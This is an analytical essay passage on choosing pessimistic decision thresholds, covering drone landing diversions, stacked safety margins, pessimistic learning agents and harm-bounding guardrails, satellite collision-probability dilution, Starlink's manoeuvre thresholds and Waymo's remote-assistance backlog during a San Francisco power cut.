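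*The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951) introduced the third rule, which minimises the worst regret. Lowering the threshold from 1.50 increases regret in the base case and reduces it in the bad case, until the two are equal at about 0.2, with a threshold of 0.43. This is a sensible compromise if the designer would be held responsible for either mistake. The same threshold minimises expected loss if the bad case has about a 30% chance.

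The two rules that don't use probabilities depend heavily on which conditions the designer lists. Suppose the designer adds a terrible case, in which one site in ten is unsafe and the gap between average scores is only 1. However unlikely that case is, the worst-loss threshold drops to −2.1, which makes the drone divert from 98% of safe sites, and the worst-regret threshold drops to −1.4, which makes it divert from 92%. The expected-loss rule takes the probability into account, but its threshold can still be cautious. If the terrible case has a 1% chance and the base case 99%, the best threshold is 0.45, and the drone diverts from a third of safe sites.

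The regret rule can also change the drone's behaviour because of an option the designer would reject. Suppose a supplier offers a radar with which the loss per landing would be 0.3 in the bad case and 5 in the base case. Nobody would fit it, but its availability reduces the lowest achievable loss in the bad case from 0.71 to 0.3. This raises every threshold's regret in that case, and the threshold the rule selects falls from 0.43 to about −0.1.

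Savage later turned against minimax rules. In the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, he listed them among "ill-founded frequentistic devices" and argued that careful study of statistical decisions leads to personal probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something. His argument supports asking the designer for a value of q, even a rough one.

### A range of probabilities

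A designer may be unable to give one value for q but willing to give a range. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Whichever colour they bet on, people prefer to draw from the first urn. No single probability explains this, because if black is less likely than one half in the second urn, red must be more likely. The preference does make sense if someone thinks the share of black balls is between 40% and 60% and judges each bet by the worst case in that range, since they then treat both bets on the second urn as having a 40% chance of winning.

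Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's choices satisfy a short list of conditions exactly when the person acts as if they had a set of possible probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected value over the set. Most of the conditions are standard, for example that preferences are consistent and don't jump. The first distinctive condition is that if a person likes two gambles equally, they must like a mixture of them at least as much as either, because mixing hedges against uncertainty. The second is that mixing two gambles with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportion, must not reverse the person's preference between them.

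If the drone's designer thinks the bad case has between a 5% and a 20% chance, the rule uses 20%, because the expected loss rises with that chance. The threshold is then 0.62, and the drone diverts from 27% of safe sites. A range from 0 to 100% gives the same threshold as Wald's rule, and a single value gives the ordinary expected-loss rule. The theorem describes people whose choices meet the conditions, but it doesn't show that a designer ought to meet them. The designer still has to justify the upper end of the range.

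### Reasons for pessimism

The expected-loss rule already treats one damaging landing as equal to 1,000 needless diversions. Adding a margin because a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm therefore counts that difference twice. People often defend pessimism this way, but the difference alone is a weak argument for it.

Irreversible losses are a better reason for pessimism. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Similarly, an operator who crashes their only drone loses all the work it would have done later. If that happens on the tenth landing, a low average loss over thousands of landings doesn't help them. The designer can include the lost future work in the loss from an unsafe landing, but only if somebody has worked out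 how much that work is worth.

Estimates of danger also tend to be too low. Test teams fly where they have permission and easy access, which usually means firm, open ground. And they rarely have enough cases. If a team inspects 100 sites and finds none unsafe, it still has little evidence that the region is safe, because a region where one site in 100 is unsafe would produce that result 37% of the time. Pessimistic assumptions are for biases that the team suspects but can't measure, since a bias of known size can be corrected in the estimate itself.

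The strongest reason for pessimistic assumptions is that some hazards have not been identified. Lowering the threshold helps with unidentified hazards that raise the score, as an unfamiliar texture might. It does not help with thin ice that looks like tarmac to the camera, because the score stays low.

### What pessimism costs

The arithmetic above assumes that a diversion means a loss of 1 unit and is otherwise safe. If one diversion in 1,000 also wrecks the drone, at a loss of 1,000 units, the average loss per diversion rises to 2 units. A threshold of −0.16 is then better than one of 1.50 only if the bad case has more than about a 32% chance, up from 15%. When the fallback is risky, a team needs much better evidence of bad conditions to justify a pessimistic threshold.

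Pessimism also makes alarms less informative. In the base case, about one diversion in 72 is warranted at a threshold of 1.50, but only one in 560 at −0.16. If a person has to approve each diversion, they may stop taking the alarms seriously. If they override one alarm in ten at random, the drone lands on about 10% of unsafe sites even at a threshold of −0.16, compared with 6.7% at 1.50 with an operator who heeds every alarm.

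Pessimism also slows learning, because diversions provide no data on the sites avoided. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies this problem with an agent that repeatedly chooses between acting and abstaining. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for acting changes gradually as inputs become less familiar.

They prove that both recklessness and caution can fail. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round, however strange the input, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every input is very unfamiliar, no method, however cautious, can guarantee that its average shortfall from the best possible choices shrinks to zero, because acting might be harmless everywhere or disastrous everywhere, and the agent can only find out by acting. A drone in a wholly new region is in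 much the same position unless someone on the ground can inspect the sites.

### How margins compound

Hejduk and Snow's main objection to conservative defaults is that engineers who adopt one tend to add more caution at "every data and decision juncture", until nobody knows how cautious the final result is.

Suppose three engineers each estimate one source of error in the drone's altitude. The errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. Each engineer reports the 95th percentile, 1.64 m, and the designer adds the three figures to get a margin of 4.93 m. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only 1.73 m, and the total exceeds 4.93 m about 0.2% of the time, rather than the 5% the designer may expect. A margin of 2.85 m would have given the intended 5%.

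Margins on the drone's threshold multiply instead of adding. Suppose one analyst triples the base rate, another triples the loss from an unsafe landing, a third divides the assumed loss from a diversion by three, and a manager divides the resulting probability threshold by three to be safe. Each step may sound modest, but together they amount to a factor of 81, which moves the score threshold from 1.50 to 0.03. The drone then diverts from 49% of safe sites, and in the base case its average loss is more than three and a half times the minimum. Without anyone having chosen that ratio, the team is now treating a damaging landing as equal to about 81,000 needless diversions.

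Stacked margins aren't always excessive. If the three altitude errors always rise and fall together, because cold air affects all three instruments, the total exceeds 4.93 m 5% of the time, compared with about 2% if the correlation between each pair is one half. Conditions that are new to one part of a system are often new to the others, so some correlation is likely. The designer can allow for that correlation only if the engineers report their best estimates and uncertainties separately from any margin.

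### Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) formalises pessimism in an idealised agent that learns from rewards. The agent keeps many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each after every observation. To decide, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a set level β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

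Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose actions on its behalf. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor decide if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random amount, or if its own worst-case estimate is zero.

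Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before. The designers don't need to have described the event or even thought of it.

The proof relies on one pessimistic model for each event. For landing on ice, this model matches the true world until the drone lands on ice, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before the landing can't distinguish it from the true model, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough to include the pessimistic model, landing on ice has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will prefer any plan with a worst-case value above zero, and if there is none, it asks the mentor.

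The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability that the agent gave the gloomy model at the start. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 0.99999999. At 95%, the formula gives a number far above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which could greatly raise the starting probability of the true model and with it w.

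The result applies to good events as well as bad ones. A drone this pessimistic would let the operator handle its first landing on any new kind of surface. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's actual behaviour are among the models, that every reward the agent really receives is above a small positive minimum, and that computing power is not a constraint. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is practical only with very simple sets of models. They also cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

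Plaut and colleagues have since addressed a weakness in this work, which is that Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with the mentor from whatever situation the agent has already reached. An agent that has wrecked its drone therefore does well if the mentor could do no better with a wrecked drone. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes all the decisions. They prove that the agent's average shortfall tends to zero, and that it asks for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The agent asks for help in situations unlike any it has seen, and assumes that similar situations call for similar actions.

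If describing a situation takes ten numbers, a run must be about four million times longer to halve the average shortfall that Plaut and colleagues' theorem allows. The theorem also requires a mentor who answers immediately, which a drone outside radio range doesn't have.

### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action and should block it if the probability of harm is above a limit C. That probability depends on which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates goes wrong if the correct member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate of harm is safe, but then one far-fetched theory can block every action. They propose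 using the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible given the data.

They prove two versions of this. The first assumes that observations are independent and come from unchanging conditions. The guardrail multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the highest product. After enough observations, the probability of harm under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true probability. The proof doesn't give the number of observations needed.

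The second version allows conditions to change. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of the probability of harm from any plausible theory never falls below the true probability. This guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, and α may have to be tiny. With 1,024 initially equally likely theories and δ set to 5%, α must be below about 1 in 20,000.

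Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated game with 1,024 theories. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. Over 10,000 games at each setting, a guardrail with a low α rejected almost every action, even when C was lenient, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over all the theories. The averaging guardrail prevented every death when C was strict.

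In this game, a strict limit on a plain average worked at least as well as caution about the theories. But averaging had an advantage because the game drew the true theory at random from the agent's own list, using the agent's starting probabilities, so the averaged estimates were as well calibrated as they could be. Designers of a drone for a new region can't count on that. The experiment also illustrates compounding, since the guardrail has two settings for caution, C and α, and a very low α made C almost irrelevant. Risks also add up over a game, as false alarms do over repeated checks. With a 10% risk of death per action, the agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps.

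Bengio and colleagues had left open how to limit the guardrail's overcaution. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changed the guardrail to compare the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from abstaining. It blocks the action if the first exceeds a set multiple of the second. This accounts for cases where abstaining is itself dangerous. But because the test uses a ratio, it treats a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% almost the same as a rise from 1% to 2%, although the second adds a hundred times as much risk. The paper's safety proof concerns AI systems that might acquire goals of their own and leaves out harm from honest mistakes due to lack of data, which is the main worry for a drone in new conditions.

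### Stating the pessimism once

Margins added to separate inputs compound, so the designer should use best estimates for every input and state the pessimism once, as the probability of a described bad case. For example, the team could record a 10% chance of wet-season conditions, which sets the threshold at 0.91. If the base case holds, needless diversions rise from 7% to 18% of safe sites, and the average loss rises from 0.13 to 0.20. Reviewers can then see both the assumption and its downside. The default for missing scores needs its own entry because the threshold does not determine it.

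The 10% is a guess, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. If the correct figure were 5% or 20%, a threshold of 0.91 would lose only 5% to 7% more than the best threshold for that figure. The team can also improve the guess by inspecting sites. Suppose it initially considers a base rate of one in 100 as likely as one in 1,000. If it then inspects 200 randomly chosen sites and finds none unsafe, the probability of the higher rate drops to about 14%. These inspections don't test whether the sensor has become worse. For that, the team needs scores from sites known to be unsafe.

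Specialists know the weaknesses of their own inputs better than the designer who sets the final margin. The designer needs that knowledge as a range around a best estimate, because a single padded figure doesn't show how much of it is padding.

Some researchers also argue that a safety system should act whenever there is any ambiguity. Hejduk and Snow reply that a team should first find out how many false alarms this would cause and how they would affect the mission. They don't object to a conservative default if the false alarms are tolerable. They write from the viewpoint of the people who run collision avoidance, who see the effects of needless manoeuvres every week but hardly ever see a collision, so they may weigh the two differently from a satellite's owner.

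The most serious objection to stating the margin openly is that a visible margin is easy to cut. A manager who wants fewer diversions can see the 10% and ask for 2%, but can't ask to reduce a margin nobody knows about. Hidden margins have probably saved some projects this way. But they fail when someone removes one by accident, for instance by replacing a padded base rate with a measured one without changing the threshold. Someone can still cut a stated margin, but they have to do so openly and can see how many more unsafe landings to expect.

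## Satellite collision avoidance as a test of pessimistic thresholds

Satellite operators use a probability threshold every day, and they have argued in print for years about how pessimistic it should be. When tracking data show that a satellite with thrusters will pass close to another object, its operator has to decide whether to move it. The score is the computed probability of a collision, the fallback is the manoeuvre, and the usual threshold is 1 in 10,000. By the formula C/(eL), and assuming that a manoeuvre removes all the risk, this threshold implies that a collision is as bad as 10,000 manoeuvres.

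*Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) describes the routine in NASA's programme. Analysts typically discover a close approach seven days ahead and update the prediction three times a day. The operator usually has to commit to a manoeuvre about two days before the approach, even if the prediction is still poor.

### How more uncertainty lowers the computed probability

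The standard calculation looks at the plane in which the two objects pass each other. Let d be the predicted miss distance, R the combined radius of the two objects, and σ the standard deviation of the position error, taken as equal in both directions. The error forms a bell-shaped hill centred on the predicted miss. Its height at the point of a direct hit is exp(−d²/(2σ²))/(2πσ²). If the objects are small compared with σ, the collision probability is roughly that height times the area πR², which gives

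R²/(2σ²) × exp(−d²/(2σ²)).

The table uses a combined radius of 20 m. Its last column gives the share of real direct hits that would trigger a manoeuvre at the usual threshold.

| Position error σ | Probability if the predicted miss is 1,000 m | Probability if the prediction is a direct hit | Real direct hits caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 2 in 100 million | 1 in 200 | 98% |
| 707 m | 1.5 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 75% |
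| 1,414 m | 0.8 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0% |
| 5,000 m | 8 in a million | 8 in a million | 0% |

If the predicted miss distance d is 1,000 m, the operator moves the satellite when the error σ is 707 m but not when it is 200 m or 5,000 m. The collision probability peaks when σ equals d/√2, which here is 707 m, and engineers call the probability diluted when σ is larger than that. Once σ exceeds 1,414 m, even a predicted direct hit can't reach the 1 in 10,000 probability that triggers a maneuver. An analyst who enters a larger error to be cautious can therefore prevent the maneuver from being triggered.

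Understating the position error can also suppress a collision warning, so neither overstating nor understating it is always cautious. If the true error is 707 m but the tracking data list it as 200 m, the computed collision probability drops from 1.5 in 10,000 to 2 in 100 million.

Hejduk and colleagues compare the two kinds of low probability to two cars in a large car park. If someone knows the cars are at opposite ends, they can be confident that the cars aren't side by side. If they know only that both cars are somewhere in the car park, the cars are still unlikely to be side by side, but better information could easily show that they are.

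*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) also describes a case in which dilution really does lower the risk of collision. Suppose two satellites are certain to collide and one fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction. The larger the push, the more likely the satellites are to miss. Poor tracking data spread out the estimate of a satellite's position in the same way, but without changing its actual path.

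They trace the effect to the small, bounded set of positions that count as a collision. Drones can have the same problem. Suppose a drone will hit a mast if it comes down within 1 m of the mast's centre, and it diverts when the computed probability of a hit exceeds 0.1%. Once its position error is more than about 22 m, it won't divert even if it is predicted to come down exactly on the mast.

### How many real collisions the threshold would catch

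The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. If a direct hit is coming, the predicted miss d differs from zero only because of tracking errors, and exp(−d²/(2σ²)) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With a threshold T, the trigger fires when that quantity exceeds 2Tσ²/R². The share of direct hits it catches is therefore

1 − 2Tσ²/R²,

or zero if this is negative. Morris, Hejduk and Newman (2025), in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, credit a general version of this formula to Sweetser and colleagues, and apply it to records from 2021 to 2024 for three satellites. One day before closest approach, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have caught on average 71% of collisions for Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi telescope. These figures cover only objects that radar and telescopes track. They come from people who work on NASA's own collision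 assessments, who call them "surprisingly low".

Balch and colleagues had found the same weakness in the threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 that NASA's programme used at the time to mark high-risk approaches. It would catch 91% of direct hits if the position error were ten times the combined radius of the two objects, 65% at twenty times, and none above about 34 times. For two small objects with a combined radius of 5 m, 34 times the radius is only 170 m, and errors of hundreds of metres are normal. Balch and colleagues conclude that no single threshold can catch collisions at a consistent rate, because the rate depends on the quality of the data for each approach.

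### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond satellites. They define false confidence as a method's tendency to give strong support to a false claim, and they prove that any method that expresses its conclusions as an ordinary probability distribution over an unknown quantity has this tendency. For any level of belief short of certainty and any frequency short of always, there is some false claim to which the method will assign at least that much belief at least that often.

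The proof uses a very small region around the true value. A spread-out distribution assigns almost no probability to that region, so it assigns a probability close to 1 to the false claim that the true value lies outside it. Because probabilities must add up to 1, any probability not assigned to "collision" automatically goes to "no collision", even when the data are too poor to support either.

Under a stricter standard, a method should assign a belief of 99% to a false claim at most 1% of the time, and likewise at every other level. An operator who follows this standard needs evidence that a satellite is safe, and poor data can't provide it.

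Many statisticians were unimpressed by the false confidence theorem. Carmichael and Williams, in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018), note that its proof depends on a region built around the true value, which nobody would know to ask about. In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), Martin conceded that the existence of claims prone to false confidence "may not be a serious concern", but warned that analysts don't know which claims are affected. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) partly answers this by proving that, for normally distributed errors, a claim of the form "the true value lies outside this rounded region" tends to get too much support when the truth is on the region's edge. "No collision" has this form, since it means that the true miss lies outside a disc.

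Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept that the satellite calculation is misleading but blame a different part of it. The usual method treats every position as equally likely beforehand and then converts positions to distances, which inflates the estimated distance. They instead work directly with the distribution of the measured distance. With a combined radius of 2, a position error of 2.5 and a measured distance of 5, the usual method gives a collision a probability of just under 5%, while theirs gives it a confidence of 22%. In simulations of a barely glancing collision, their method was more than 95% confident of a miss in only 5% of cases, however noisy the data. The usual method made that mistake more often as the noise grew.

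The NASA analysts don't dispute the arithmetic. Hejduk and colleagues write that a low, diluted probability can't be taken as a sign that the satellite is safe. Cunen and colleagues observe that experienced assessors use the probability to find dangerous approaches, not to guarantee safety. The remaining dispute is over what an operator should do when the data can't show either danger or safety.

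### Two more cautious rules

Salvatore Alfano, who described dilution in the early 2000s, proposed replacing a diluted probability with the highest value it could reach. The analyst keeps the predicted miss distance and the shape of the error fixed, and shrinks the error's size until the probability peaks. In the worked example the peak is 1.5 in 10,000, so the operator would move the satellite even if σ were 5,000 m.

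Alfano's rule helps less than it seems to when tracking is very poor. For a combined radius of 20 m, the peak collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 only if the predicted miss is less than about 1,210 m. With an error of 5,000 m, objects on course for a direct hit would have a predicted miss that small only about 3% of the time. The rule would miss the other 97% or so of these collisions, while the usual rule would miss all of them. Hejduk and colleagues also object that new tracking data usually change the predicted miss as well as the error, so the collision probability may later exceed the calculated maximum.

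Balch and colleagues propose a rule that becomes more cautious as the data get worse. The analyst draws an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position, large enough to contain its true position with a chosen confidence, and the operator acts if the ellipsoids overlap. With ellipsoids four standard deviations in radius, the rule misses at most 0.227% of real collisions if the errors are normally distributed and their stated sizes are right. An overlap means only that a collision is still possible. Balch and colleagues expect a prudent operator to gather more tracking data first, and to move the satellite only if the overlap remains.

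### The case for presuming a miss

NASA's programme presumes a miss partly because manoeuvres carry their own risks. Hejduk and colleagues list stuck thrusters, other mechanical failures, and the loss of scientific data until the satellite returns to its normal orbit.

They also point to debris that nobody can track. They cite an estimate of 500,000 pieces of at least 1 cm in orbit, large enough to destroy most satellites, but only about 22,000 objects are catalogued. Roughly 95% of potentially fatal collisions therefore cannot be predicted. They find it inconsistent to launch despite that risk and then demand large manoeuvres for tracked objects whose positions are almost as uncertain.

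This argument is weaker than it looks, because being unable to avoid untracked objects doesn't justify ignoring the collisions that operators can prevent. Avoiding every tracked object would remove only a small part of the total danger to the satellite, which limits what caution can achieve. But tracked objects are larger, and hitting one can create a large amount of debris that threatens other satellites. Hejduk and Snow counted the approaches in which dilution changed the decision. One day ahead, 70% of those at 600 to 800 km and 87% of those at 350 to 500 km involved objects that would produce at least 100 pieces of debris larger than 5 cm in a collision.

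NASA's strongest argument is the number of manoeuvres. The table gives the approaches that would call for action one day ahead. The first row gives total counts for twelve satellites near 700 km in 2017 and 2018, and includes only diluted approaches. The other rows give yearly rates per satellite for October 2018 to December 2023.

| Satellites | Usual rule | Maximum probability | Overlapping ellipsoids |
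|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve near 700 km, diluted approaches only | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| At 600–800 km, per satellite per year | 1.1 | 2.3 | 78 |
| At 350–500 km, per satellite per year | 7.8 | 11.4 | 247 |

The overlap rule used 95% regions in the first row and three standard deviations in the others, which partly explains why the ratios differ. The first row is equivalent to about one diluted approach per satellite per month. Based on the later counts, a satellite would have to respond more than once a week at 600 to 800 km, and more than four times a week at 350 to 500 km. Balch has acknowledged that the rule may be unworkable.

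The maximum-probability rule is much less burdensome for operators. In 2019 Hejduk and colleagues thought that operators could tolerate it only until the Space Fence, a new American radar, multiplied the number of tracked objects. In 2024 Hejduk and Snow judged that the extra events in both groups were probably manageable. They suggested that operators could keep using the usual probability and handle the few critically diluted cases as exceptions.

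These counts of responses don't show how many collisions each rule would prevent. Collisions are too rare to measure a miss rate from the records, and when a satellite manoeuvres, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't.

### Testing the miss distance

Another approach starts by presuming a collision and asks how surprising the prediction would then be. If a direct hit is coming and the errors are equal in both directions, the chance of a predicted miss of at least d is

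exp(−d²/(2σ²)).

Statisticians call this a p-value. The operator moves the satellite unless the p-value falls below a set limit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, for example, the rule catches 99.99% of direct hits, no matter how poor the tracking is.

This expression is the second factor of the collision probability. The two rules disagree only because of the first factor, R²/(2σ²). With an error of 5,000 m, a predicted direct hit has a p-value of 1 because it is perfectly consistent with a collision, but the first factor reduces its collision probability to 8 in a million. That factor is small because the satellite is small compared with the region where the other object might be. Morris and colleagues show that the factor depends on an unstated assumption that every possible miss was equally likely before anyone took a measurement.

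*Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves for a closely related test that the collision probability never exceeds the p-value, even when the errors are unequal. It also compares the two on 76,225 close approaches from NASA, using the prediction made nearest to 12 hours before each approach. With both limits at 1 in 10,000, the usual rule flagged 315 approaches and the test flagged 11,576, including all 315. Raising the test's limit to 1 in 10 reduced its alarms to 5,246, but it did not flag 79 of the 315. None of the approaches ended in a collision, so these figures measure disagreement between the rules, not mistakes.

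The disagreement shrank when every position error was assumed to be ten times smaller. The test at 1 in 10,000 then flagged 1,791 approaches, and the usual rule flagged 197. Morris and colleagues give a lower, preliminary figure for the burden, about eight times as many manoeuvres as now at that limit. They add that a limit of 1 in 10 or higher would still catch at least as large a share of collisions as the present rule does.

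A p-value limit caps the share of real collisions that the operator misses, however many manoeuvres that takes. With a limit on collision probability, the operator weighs each manoeuvre against the harm it is likely to prevent, which gives the lowest expected loss if the probabilities are calibrated. If true misses are spread evenly, only about 8 in a million approaches with a predicted direct hit and an error of 5,000 m would be collisions. An operator who moves for all of them treats one collision as at least as bad as 125,000 manoeuvres. That may be right for a satellite in a crowded orbit, but somebody should choose that ratio deliberately.

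Poor data also make a manoeuvre less effective. With an error of 5,000 m, increasing a predicted miss from zero to 1 km lowers the collision probability by only 2%. This makes e 0.02 in the formula C/(eL), so the threshold should be fifty times higher than for a manoeuvre that removes all the risk. Cutting the probability tenfold would take a shift of nearly 11 km, compared with about 430 m when the error is 200 m. More tracking is usually better than moving, if the data can arrive in time.

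It is still unclear whether the usual collision probabilities are calibrated. Morris and colleagues compared accumulated collision probabilities with a model of how much debris crosses each orbit. The two roughly agreed for the satellite NOAA 20. For ICESat-2, the accumulated probability was much higher than the model's estimate, although they had expected the assumption of evenly spread misses to make it too low. They conclude that one of the two methods must be wrong for ICESat-2, but they cannot tell which.

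### Adding up the risks

Small risks accumulate over thousands of close approaches, as false alarms do over repeated checks. For the Hubble Space Telescope, which can't manoeuvre, Morris and colleagues calculate about a 1.2% chance of at least one collision from 2021 to 2024, assuming that collisions are independent. They warn against interpreting such a total as a long-run frequency, because it depends on the assumption behind each individual probability.

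The total can also make a threshold look more effective than it is. Calculated this way, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would remove 91% of Terra's collision risk, but it would catch only 71% of its collisions. Badly tracked approaches explain much of the difference. Dilution gives them low probabilities, so the threshold misses them, but they add little to the total. The shares of risk removed and collisions caught were closer for the other two satellites, at 46% and 39% for Fermi and 67% and 70% for NOAA 20.

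### Starlink's falling threshold

SpaceX has gone much further than NASA. SpaceX (2026) reports that its Starlink internet satellites now move when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million, about 1/330 of the usual threshold. Criteria based on miss distance also trigger some manoeuvres. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the fleet made 207,152 manoeuvres, equivalent to about 36 a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one.

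In the worked example, the new threshold would catch 96% of direct hits even with an error of 5,000 m, while the usual one would catch none. Building pessimism into the threshold works as intended, whereas inflating the error backfires. However, if the probabilities are calibrated, SpaceX is accepting more than 3 million manoeuvres to prevent one collision for close approaches right at the threshold.

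SpaceX lowered its threshold in steps. It was 1 in 100,000 in the first half of 2021, according to Communications Daily's *SpaceX Reports 2,219 Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (2021). Space Intel Report wrote that SpaceX attributed the number of maneuvers more to its own standard than to the danger of the orbit. The threshold was the same in SpaceX's mid-2022 filing and the one after it. Kratos reported a lower threshold for the second half of 2024, and de Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, reported another reduction in the following half-year.

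| Six months to the end of | Threshold | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,219 |
| May 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 6,873 |
| November 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 13,612 |
| November 2023 | not stated | 24,410 |
| November 2024 | lower | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | lower again | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | not stated | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 3 in 10 million | 207,152 |

The number of manoeuvres in the table rose elevenfold, to 24,410, before the first reported reduction in the threshold, so a lower threshold does not explain the whole increase. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, reports that Starlink grew from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026, while the number of working spacecraft in orbit rose from around 10,000 to about 16,000. Doubling the satellites in one band of altitude roughly quadruples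 the number of pairs that could collide. However, *Starlink close encounters decrease despite ever-growing number of satellites* reported that the number of manoeuvres did not rise in the second half of 2023, although the fleet was larger.

Manoeuvres per satellite rose three- to fourfold, from about 12 a year in late 2022 to between 36 and 46 in 2026. This rate adjusts for the growth of the fleet but not for the crowding around it. A rough calculation of the threshold's effect assumes that misses are spread evenly and that the combined radius is 20 m. Lowering the threshold from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 10 million then multiplies manoeuvres by 1.6 if the tracking error is 200 m, by 2 if it is 707 m and by 3.2 if it is 2,000 m. The lower threshold could therefore explain a small part of the rise or most of it, depending on how well others track the objects Starlink meets. Ten objects, all belonging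 to other operators, caused 13,541 of the latest manoeuvres.

The comparison is clearer for the half-year to May 2024, when the satellites made about 50,000 manoeuvres. Hugh Lewis, a British researcher who follows these reports, estimated that they would have made about 25,000 at the old threshold, similar to the number in each of the two previous half-years. He attributed most of the increase to the lower threshold.

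A lower threshold can't make up for missing data. SpaceX lists 22 approaches in the latest half-year in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as planned. Late or inconsistent predictions of the other object's path caused 19 of these failures, and outages of the service that distributes warnings caused the other three. SpaceX also complains that some operators publish impossible trajectories or understate their position errors, which can make the calculated probability of a dangerous collision too low to cross any threshold.

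Lewis told Pultarova that even a successful manoeuvre leaves a collision probability of about one in a million, and that Starlink may pass a million manoeuvres in total by June 2027. At that risk, a million manoeuvres would carry a 63% chance of at least one collision. His estimate may be too pessimistic, because SpaceX starts a manoeuvre at a lower risk, 3 in 10 million. If each manoeuvre left that much risk, the chance would be 26%.

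### Who can afford a low threshold

Under the formula C/(eL), two operators can choose very different thresholds without either being wrong. SpaceX has a low C, the cost of a manoeuvre. Its satellites manoeuvre automatically, so nobody has to plan each response. They also resemble each other, and the company routinely replaces them, so a brief disturbance to one matters less than it would to a space telescope. SpaceX's L, the loss from a collision, is probably higher, because debris from one Starlink satellite would threaten thousands of others in nearby orbits.

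A NASA science satellite often has no substitute, and a manoeuvre can interrupt its measurements. The burden of a manoeuvre also depends on altitude. Hejduk and Snow note that satellites at 350 to 500 km have to fire their thrusters regularly to stay in orbit, so operators can often avoid a collision by shifting or slightly changing a planned burn. At higher altitudes, avoiding a collision more often requires an extra manoeuvre.

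SpaceX acknowledges that its manoeuvres are expensive, and Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an association for space safety, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts", using up fuel and shortening their lives. Morris and colleagues keep the threshold at 1 in 10,000 in their own programme, but they think operators of large, automated fleets could find a guaranteed detection rate worth many more manoeuvres. The same reasoning applies to drones. A company with hundreds of interchangeable drones and a spare landing pad on every block can divert at a much lower probability of harm than a survey team with one drone and a single safe field at the edge of its range.

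## Checking that the fallback can handle the alarms

A low threshold makes sense only if the fallback still works when many vehicles need it at once. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a fallback that worked well on ordinary days but failed on the evening of 20 December 2025, when a large part of San Francisco lost power.

### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the fallback is to wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

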